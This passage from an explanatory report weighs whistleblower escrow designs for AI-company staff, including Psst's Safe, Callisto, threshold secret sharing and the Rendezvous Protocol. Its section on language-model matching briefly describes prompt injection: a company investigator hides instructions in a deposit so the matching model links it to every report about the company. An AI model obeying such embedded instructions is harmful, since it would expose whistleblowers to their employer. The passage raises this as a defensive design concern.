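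Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge other drawbacks. Investigators might start to ignore complaints from only one person. Depositors might collude, or invent a complaint to find out whether anyone else has made one. The accused may have to answer a detailed record of something they barely remember, so Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting possible defendants deposit their own accounts. This last problem seems smaller at an AI developer, where test reports and access logs preserve details that people may forget.

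### Sealed letters, dead man's switches and class actions

A sealed letter left with a solicitor also keeps information for later, but it is opened on a fixed date, on the writer's death or on the writer's instructions, whether or not anyone else knows the same thing.

A dead man's switch sends a message unless its owner keeps cancelling it. Ayres and Unkovic mention a website, Just In Case I Die, that emails a stored message if the user fails to log in. A switch might reassure someone who fears being silenced, but it could also send out a company's secrets if its owner is in hospital and can't cancel it.

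In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of many others with the same claim. Someone still has to sue first, normally under their own name. The engineer also has no loss to sue over. Two people matched through an escrow might later sue together, but the escrow itself involves no court.

### How Psst's Safe works

Psst opened its Safe in January 2025. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), its co-founder Jennifer Gibson describes an earlier case in which three people at Meta each knew part of how the company was moderating posts. They worked separately, two with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out.

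Before depositing anything, the engineer would have to answer questions about their device. Besides the usual warning against work equipment, Psst's *Safe* page tells visitors to leave if their own device has any of the employer's software on it. The engineer would then select the employer and the subject from lists and describe the concern in a text box. The Safe takes only text, which keeps out documents with hidden marks or file data. The form offers Psst's depositors three choices:

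- keep the deposit encrypted until another one matches it, and then speak to a lawyer;
- send it to Psst's lawyers immediately;
- save it privately with a date stamp, in case they want to act later.

The depositor's browser encrypts the text, and only Psst's legal team has the key. The lawyers promise to open a waiting deposit only after a match, but nothing technical stops them from opening it sooner. TIME points out that an opponent could also sue Psst for the key, which Psst says it would fight. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes a prototype that would remove much of the need to trust one key holder.

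Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches. It also says that an intruder in the database would see only garbled code, which seems to contradict this. An intruder who couldn't read a concern might still learn that someone had deposited one about safety testing at the engineer's company.

These labels are also crude. The engineer's report about an omitted biological-risk result could match a colleague's complaint about a different test, and the lawyers would have to open both to find out. A more precise label, such as the name of the test, would avoid this but reveal much more if it leaked. Callisto, the project Psst loosely modelled the Safe on, can match people on an assailant's phone number or social media account. A missing test result has no similar identifier that a witness could safely enter.

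When two deposits match, the lawyers contact each depositor separately, provided that person has asked for this and left contact details, which can be an anonymous email address. Each conversation is privileged, and neither depositor learns who the other is unless both agree. They can act together, separately or not at all. Psst may help them file a report with a regulator, talk to Congress or work with a journalist. Unlike in Ayres and Unkovic's design, a match does not by itself send anything to the authorities.

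Depositors who choose to hear from a lawyer, now or after a match, also confirm that they are seeking legal advice, which supports the claim to privilege. That claim may be weaker in court for a deposit saved privately, because the depositor has not yet asked a lawyer for anything.

Psst has published little about its results. Gibson told GIJN that the Safe had found at least one match among its 55 first-year users, but could not give details. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. She also said that Psst needed to make more people aware of the matching feature.

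### Callisto's record in universities

Callisto has offered matching to survivors of sexual assault at American universities since 2015, which makes it the longest-running practical test of the idea. In the original version, students could write a time-stamped record, send it to their university, or let the university see it only if another student named the same person.

According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, users entered 30.1% of completed records into the matching system. Of the records entered since 2015, 10% had matched, and the figure for the latest year was 15%. Both are below the roughly 25% in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, though some of the unmatched records may have matched later. Callisto also claims that survivors who visited its site were six times more likely to report to their university or the police. This does not show that the site caused the difference,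 because people thinking of reporting are more likely to visit such a site.

Few students used the system. Only 9.1% of undergraduates with access had ever visited their university's Callisto site. At Stanford, 9% of students knew they could use it, according to The Stanford Daily's *Callisto Campus, tool for documenting sexual assault at colleges, discontinued* (2020).

Some universities did not want Callisto either. The University of Wisconsin turned down a fully funded version (The Badger Herald, *UW denies implementation of Callisto sexual assault reporting services, students demand answers*, 2019). Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, says in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence* that universities lacked the money. She believes they also did not want to identify repeat offenders, because that could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. She says survivors wanted to know about a match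 before the university did. (The interviewer is a former chair of Callisto's board.)

Callisto no longer relies on universities. Since October 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use its new system, and matches go to a legal counsellor who contacts each survivor separately. Psst avoids the same conflict of interest by sending matches to lawyers instead of employers.

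The management researchers Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media names into Callisto, presumably to find out whether anyone has accused them. A counsellor therefore checks every match before telling the people involved. Callisto also refuses attachments, because people uploaded terabytes of files to run up its costs.

Callisto's argument for matching depends partly on the claim that repeat offenders commit about 90% of campus assaults. Critics dispute the study behind that figure, according to CU Independent's *Anonymous repeat offender detection service connects survivors* (2023). Callisto acknowledges problems with the research but maintains that serial offenders commit the vast majority of assaults. An escrow for AI staff depends less on repeat offending, because several colleagues can witness the same omission.

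Callisto's history also shows that deposited reports are at risk when the organization holding them gets into trouble. In 2020 it planned to delete the records in its old system, and it could not warn the people who had made them because it had kept no list of users. It reversed the decision after complaints. In September 2024 it ran short of money and closed the system to new accounts. It said it needed $1 million to survive and would have to delete the data if it dissolved. Donors rescued it. Callisto's *Our Impact* now reports accounts in 49 states and some matches among three or more survivors, but does not give the total needed to calculate a current match rate.

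### The engineer's chances of a match

Suppose n other people saw the missing test result, and each deposits a report with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that the engineer finds at least one match is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Eleven other people opened the test report that week. If each has a 10% chance of depositing, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹¹, or 31%, so the engineer has a 69% chance of a match.

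| Other witnesses | Chance that each deposits | Threshold, including the engineer | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 2 | 69% |
| 11 | 2% | 2 | 20% |
| 11 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 34% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 19% |

Raising the threshold to three reports cuts the chance of release by more than half, because in 38% of cases exactly one other person deposits a report. The row with four other witnesses fits the omission best, since only five people had read both the test report and the summary.

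Even 10% is probably optimistic. If as few AI staff know about the Safe as Stanford students knew about Callisto, fewer than one in ten could deposit anything, and fear would stop some of them. People at the same company are also unlikely to decide independently whether to deposit. Suppose there is an even chance that management has frightened everybody into silence, and otherwise each colleague has a 20% chance of depositing. Each colleague's overall chance is still 10%, but the engineer's chance of a match falls from 69% to 46%.

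### Objections to waiting

If nobody else deposits a report, nobody reads the engineer's. With eleven other witnesses, this happens 31% of the time if each has a 10% chance of depositing, and 80% of the time if each has a 2% chance. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors go ahead alone at any time, and people who deposit in the Safe can change their minds about waiting. A time limit would also help, because a depositor can easily keep hoping for a match until it is too late. When the limit expires, the escrow should ask the engineer whether to go ahead, because sending the report automatically would break the promise that persuaded the engineer to deposit it. Psst does not appear to offer a time limit.

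Waiting is especially dangerous when the release is three weeks away. Suppose each of the eleven colleagues has a 10% chance of depositing a report over the next year, spread evenly across it. The chance that at least one does within three weeks is only about 6%.

A threshold of one for grave dangers would solve this, since a lawyer would read the report at once. Nobody else can judge the danger while the report is sealed, so the depositor would have to decide whether it was grave. Some would exaggerate, but wasting an hour of a lawyer's time is far less serious than missing a biological weapon. With a threshold of one, though, the escrow is just an ordinary way to contact a lawyer. The engineer should use the Safe's option to contact one now. Waiting for a match makes more sense for someone with one piece of a pattern, such as a single sign that the company regularly leaves out bad results.

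An escrow may also attract people who would otherwise have reported directly. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, the benefit disappeared once about 30% of the people who would have complained directly used the escrow instead. Psst's experience is mildly reassuring because most of its early users asked for a lawyer immediately, but nobody knows what the others would have done without the Safe. The danger would grow if regulators began to distrust a lone report because the person who made it had not waited for a match.

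Two colleagues could agree to deposit matching reports, or one person could make two deposits. Ayres and Unkovic suggest checking whether the depositors lived in different cities or attended the university at different times, but that helps little with twelve people who work together. Lawyers can question each depositor separately, though two friends may have agreed on their answers. A colleague whom the engineer has persuaded to deposit a report may still be a real witness.

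The employer could abuse an escrow more seriously by having an investigator deposit a vague concern about safety testing at the company and wait for a match. Psst would not reveal the other person's name, but the company would learn from the match that someone had made a deposit. The lawyers should therefore check both depositors before telling either about the match, as Callisto's counsellors do. Psst's broad labels make this check more important, because the investigator only needs to guess the right area of work.

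A match also gives people less cover in a small team. If the company learns that two of the twelve readers made reports, a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of finding a source, compared with 1 in 12 for a single report. One depositor's mistake could also expose both, although a depositor who does not know the other's name cannot reveal it. The company could still punish both people, though this may look worse than punishing one.

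The lawyers can reduce the risk by using the second account only to check the first, then writing to the AI Office without saying how many people had come forward. This would work much less well if only three people knew about the result. The engineer would have a 19% chance of a match, and if one came, two of the three suspects would be sources. In a group that small, the engineer would do better to see a lawyer alone.

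## Escrow that no single party can open

Psst's lawyers hold the only key to the deposits in its Safe, so an engineer who uses it has to trust one organization. A hacker could steal the key, a court could order Psst to use it, someone could bribe a staff member, or a lawyer could open the wrong deposit by mistake. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) adds that two witnesses who trust different escrows will never find each other. The paper proposes dividing every report among several organizations, so that no single one can open it.

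### Hiding a number on a line

The method for dividing a report is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the secret is the number 7, it can be represented by a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Three organizations each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16).

An organization with only the point (1, 10) cannot find the secret, because a line through that point could cross the vertical axis anywhere. A slope of 1 would make the secret 9, and a slope of 6 would make it 4. But any two organizations can work out the slope from their points. The first two get a slope of (13 − 10)/(2 − 1) = 3, and subtracting that from 10 gives them the secret, 7. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of organizations required from two to three.

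In practice, the secret is usually the key that decrypts a report. The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so a single point leaves every possible secret equally likely.

The organizations can calculate with secrets they cannot see. Suppose a second secret, 5, lies on the line y = 5 + 2x. If each organization adds its two values, the results are 17, 22 and 27. These lie on a new line that crosses the axis at 12, the sum of the two secrets. The organizations can also multiply secrets, but they have to exchange messages to do so. Several servers can use these calculations to match reports that nobody has read.

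### Secure Allegation Escrows

Arun and colleagues' system has a certifying authority that checks identities, several operators with different interests who each run a server, and a recipient for matched reports. It works in four steps:

1. The engineer proves their identity to the authority, which could be an employer or an office that checks passports, and registers with every operator. The engineer's computer creates a set of single-use keys, perhaps ten a year, and gives each server only a share of each key. The servers jointly certify the keys without seeing them whole.
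2. To file a report, the engineer connects through Tor and presents one key with its certificate. Each server can check that the key belongs to a registered person, but not to whom. The engineer also sends the encrypted report, shares of the key that opens it, shares of a number calculated from the report's tags, and a threshold.
3. The servers compare the tags with those of other reports.
4. When enough reports match, the operators combine their shares, decrypt the reports and look up the authors. The recipient gets both the texts and the names.

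The system therefore keeps the engineer's name secret only until a match. It suits someone willing to be identified to the recipient alongside others, but not someone who wants to stay anonymous.

The tags might be the name of the company and a type of wrongdoing from a list. Software turns them into a number, x, and gives each server a share. The servers also hold shares of a secret key, k, which no operator has ever seen whole. Together they calculate a code:

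code = G^(1/(x + k))

G is a fixed public value. To find 1/(x + k) without revealing x, the servers multiply x + k by a random number that is also split among them, and reveal only the product, which looks random. Each server then divides its share of the random number by this product to get its share of 1/(x + k).

Identical tags always produce identical codes, so every server can compare the codes openly without learning the tags. An ordinary hash would be much weaker, because the company could hash every likely tag and look for a match. The company can't test guesses against these codes on its own computers because it doesn't have k.

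### How each depositor's threshold works

The escrow releases a group of matching reports only if the number of reports in the group is at least as high as every threshold in it. Suppose three matching reports have thresholds of two, three and five. The escrow releases none of them. If another matching report arrives with a threshold of three, the escrow releases the reports with thresholds of two, three and three together, and the one with a threshold of five stays sealed.

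The servers do this with numbered buckets, each with its own key, and can compare only reports in the same bucket. A bucket's number is how many more matches each report in it needs. The first report with a threshold of three stays in bucket 2 until the new one is added. The pair now needs one more match, so the servers copy it to bucket 1, which holds the report with a threshold of two. Bucket 1 now has three matching reports, enough to meet all their thresholds. The report with a threshold of five is still in bucket 4, so the servers have not compared it with the others.

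The buckets guard against probing, in which someone files a false report to find out whether a real one exists. Without them, a company investigator who controlled one server could file a report with a threshold of 1,000, compare it with everything in the system and never risk its release. The buckets let the investigator detect only reports that would be released together with the false one, which carries the investigator's name.

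This protection makes it hard to withdraw a report. With thresholds above two, the operators may learn that reports match before the reports are due for release. If depositors could then withdraw, an investigator could look for a match and delete the evidence. Arun and colleagues propose allowing withdrawal only while a report has no known match, with a delay of up to a week. The engineer should therefore file only what they would be willing to see released immediately.

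### What the operators can do together

More than half of the operators, working together, can open any report and identify its author without waiting for a match. A smaller group can do neither, even with the help of dishonest depositors. A single operator can stop the matching by refusing to take part, but the others can tell which one refused.

Adding servers makes reports harder to open but easier to block. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of refusing to cooperate, independently of the others.

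| Servers | Corrupt operators needed to open a report | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that at least one refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 61% |

Blocking is the less serious failure, because the honest operators can exclude the one responsible, whereas nobody can make an exposed report secret again.

Arun and colleagues tested a prototype with three to nine servers in cities from Virginia to Mumbai. Registering a key took tens of seconds, and the servers handled at most a few reports a minute. That is fast enough for this purpose, since even at one report a minute, the system could process a report from each of the 4,000 staff at the engineer's company in under three days. The work for each report stays roughly constant as the number of stored reports grows, and the test simulated a million of them. All the servers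 ran on Amazon's cloud, which is fine for a speed test, but in a real escrow, running every server on one company's cloud would bring back much of the weakness the design is meant to remove.

### Callisto's simpler design

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate line for each accused person. A survivor enters an identifier for the assailant, such as a phone number. A key server, without learning the identifier, helps turn it into a code that determines the line. Each report supplies one point on that line, so two reports about the same person are enough to recover the key, and only outside lawyers can then decrypt the details. The design needs less cooperation between servers than Arun and colleagues' system, but it has a fixed threshold of two and protects users less well. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) notes that the key server can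 see when each user makes an accusation. The person running the database could also work with one dishonest user to count the accusations against anyone they named.

### The Rendezvous Protocol

The Applied Social Media Lab built the Rendezvous Protocol for Psst. The protocol suits the engineer better because depositors don't have to register their names. They tag each report with a company and an issue, and "AI safety" is one of the lab's own examples. Two reports match if both tags are the same.

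The engineer's device encrypts the report so that only the recipient's private key can open it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to independent servers, along with the tags and a proof of affiliation. When enough reports have the same tags, each server separately sends its fragments to the recipient. The recipient can reassemble and decrypt the reports once enough servers have done this. The recipient sets the threshold, so the engineer can't ask for a higher one.

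The device encrypts the report before splitting it, so dishonest operators who pooled their fragments would have only an encrypted report. In Arun and colleagues' system, a dishonest majority could read the report. The Rendezvous Protocol also doesn't require every fragment, so one operator cannot block a release by withholding its own. If an operator sends a forged fragment, the recipient can identify that operator.

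The weak point of the escrow is the recipient. If Psst held the private key and also controlled enough of the servers, it could open a report before any match, and depositors would again have to rely on its promise not to. Psst would need to choose server operators it does not control.

The tags are also a weakness. According to Trapp, a server categorizes each report by company and issue, and she does not describe any way to hide these categories from the operator. She says outsiders cannot tell whether one person or many have raised the same concern, but a corrupt operator might be able to see that somebody at the engineer's company had deposited a report about AI safety.

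### What trusted hardware can prove

Some Intel and AMD processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and detects changes to it. If each server ran the matching program in an enclave, a dishonest administrator could not simply read the tags or change the rules.

Remote attestation gives depositors the evidence they need that the enclave exists and contains the right program. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The depositor's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code before sending anything.

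Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes. Somebody independent still has to read the code, and the engineer has to trust the software that does the checking. Attestation also cannot prove that two reports are honest or that the recipient will behave well.

The hardware may have flaws, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of them. She suggests using enclaves from several manufacturers together with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one kind of processor. Enclaves seem best used as an extra obstacle for a dishonest operator rather than a replacement for independent operators.

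### Deciding which reports match

Cryptography can show whether two hidden tags are identical, but not whether two people mean the same thing. The choice of tags therefore largely determines whether the engineer can find somebody else who saw that the release summary left out a biological-risk result.

| Tag | Unrelated reports it could join | True matches it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Almost any complaint about a dangerous model | Few |
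| Biological-risk testing | A complaint about a different test | A colleague who chose "misleading management" |
| Name of the test, with "omitted from summary" | Very few | A colleague who remembered the name differently or described the omission in another way |

A coarse tag can make the escrow open reports before enough of them are about the same concern. If depositors at one company had 20 equally common safety concerns and tagged them all "AI safety", an escrow with a threshold of two would open the first two reports, which would be about different concerns 95% of the time.

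Fine-grained tags make a match much less likely. Suppose each report has three tags, and two people describing the same omission have a 70% chance of choosing the same value for each. They would agree on all three only 34% of the time. In the earlier example, the engineer had a 34% chance of matching at least one of four other witnesses, each with a 10% chance of depositing a report. If their tags also had to agree, that chance would fall to about 13%.

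Finer tags don't protect the engineer from the employer either, because the company knows the names of its own tests. Its investigators could file one report for each suspicious test and learn much more from a match than from a match on a coarse tag. They couldn't guess a secret phrase, but colleagues could share one only if they had already talked to each other.

The best compromise is probably to match reports using a fixed list of perhaps 20 or 30 types of concern, then have a lawyer check each match. This gives up some secrecy, since the lawyer will sometimes open two unrelated reports, but it catches matches that a search for identical wording would miss. Neither depositor needs to know that the lawyer looked.

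### A language model as matchmaker

Psst has considered replacing the tags with a language model. In January 2025, TIME reported that Jennifer Gibson had outlined a version of the Safe in which a closed model would compare the reports, so that even she would not see a report unless it matched another. In an earlier funding proposal, Psst planned to add a model on a closed network in early 2025, along with better authentication.

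A model could flag that "they buried the bio result" and "the launch summary omits a dangerous-capability test" may refer to the same event. It could also link reports of different parts of a larger pattern, which matching identical tags would not do. This is a serious advantage if each insider sees only a small part of what the company is doing.

But the model has to read the reports, so they must exist in readable form somewhere. "Closed" should mean that the model runs on computers Psst controls, with no connection to an AI developer, which might be a depositor's own employer. An enclave could hide the reports from Psst's staff, but it would hold every report the model was comparing, so a single flaw could expose them all.

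Even a fairly accurate model would make many false matches. Checking every pair among 55 reports takes 1,485 comparisons. If none of the reports were related and the model was wrong 1% of the time, it would produce about 15 false matches. Comparing only reports about the same company would reduce that number.

An investigator could also exploit the model by depositing a vague report that resembles many possible concerns, or by hiding instructions in the report that tell the model to match it with everything about the company. Such instructions would have no effect on a simple comparison of tags.

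It is also unclear how a threshold would work. Suppose one report describes an omitted test, a second describes a rushed release, and a third describes both. The third matches each of the others, but the first two have nothing in common. Arun and colleagues leave open whether these reports should count as a group of three.

A safer use would be to run a small model on the depositor's own device, where it could read the report and suggest a tag from the fixed list for the depositor to confirm. Two people reporting the same problem would then be more likely to choose the same tag, and the escrow could still compare tags without reading any reports. The model would make mistakes, but it would not need access to anybody else's report.

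### False deposits by the company

Kuykendall and colleagues show that if an escrow doesn't check identities, a guilty person can easily find out whether someone has accused them. If the threshold is three, an offender can accuse himself twice under false names. If someone else has already accused him, the total reaches three and he finds out. In general, a threshold of t requires t − 1 false reports. They also found that a dishonest user of Callisto's 2018 design could submit several accusations under random identities, or frame another user by submitting one in that user's name.

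Tying each report to a registered person makes probing riskier, because false reports are revealed under real names. Kuykendall et al. and Arun et al. both rely on this deterrent. It may work against an individual who fears prosecution, but it seems much weaker against a company. An investigator acting on the employer's orders may not care if a lawyer learns their name, and a company with 4,000 staff can probably find two willing people. If the company also acted as the certifying authority, it could register employees who don't exist.

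Proof of affiliation does not solve this, since the investigator does work at the company. Ring signatures that reveal double signing would at least force the company to use a different person for each false report.

Who receives the matched reports matters more. Arun and colleagues suggest that the escrow could send them to the depositors themselves, to avoid relying on a central authority. This would be disastrous for the engineer, because an investigator could file one false report and receive the engineer's report and name. An escrow for AI staff should send matches only to lawyers, as Psst and Callisto do.

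### Colluding operators and court orders

An escrow gains little from having three operators if they all depend on the same donor, use the same cloud provider or run software with the same flaw. An escrow that serves Google's staff should not put most of its servers in Google's cloud. A university, a law firm and a press-freedom group in different countries would be a more convincing combination.

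Even one corrupt operator may see when reports arrive. If a report came in a few hours after a tense meeting about a release, the company could guess that someone at the meeting filed it. Arun and colleagues therefore propose that honest operators file dummy reports at random times, with random tags so that they never match anything. Early registration also helps, because signing up on the day of the meeting would look suspicious. Arun and colleagues suggest that a company could enrol its staff when they join, but few frontier developers would have a reason to do so.

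Even an honest operator may have to obey a court order. Rajan and colleagues explain that if any of Callisto's employees could decrypt a report, a court could compel Callisto to decrypt it. By the same reasoning, a court with power over a majority of the operators in Arun and colleagues' system could probably order them to open a report. Spreading the operators across countries so that no country has a majority would make this harder, though governments can ask one another for help.

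The Rendezvous Protocol does better on this point, because a court would need the recipient's private key as well as enough fragments. If the recipient is the engineer's lawyer, privilege should also protect the contents. But if a server stores readable tags and arrival times, a court could obtain those from a single operator.

Callisto's 2018 design also tried to prevent a court from linking a known person to their activity. It stored a hash of each user's email address combined with a four-digit PIN. There are only 10,000 possible PINs, so anyone who had the database and knew the address could probably try them all.

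### What is in service

Each of the two live escrows, Psst's Safe and Callisto's current Vault service, still depends heavily on one organization. Culture of Respect's directory entry *Callisto Vault* describes Vault as an encrypted platform and rates the evidence for the programme as "emerging". It is unclear how closely Vault follows the 2018 design.

Secure Allegation Escrows and the Rendezvous Protocol exist as prototypes, but there appears to be no public evidence that any insider has used either. Kuykendall and colleagues' protocol, WhoToo, would reveal less to the operators than Arun and colleagues' system, but each new report would take more computation as the number of stored reports grew. Nobody had built WhoToo by 2020, according to Arun and colleagues. Psst's matching by language model also appears to be only a plan.

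Freedom of the Press Foundation worked on Sunder, a tool meant to make secret sharing easier for whistleblowers and newsrooms, but stopped in June 2019. Besides software, an escrow would need several organizations to keep their servers secure for years, answer court orders and replace any operator that dropped out. No group of organizations appears to have publicly offered to do this for AI staff.
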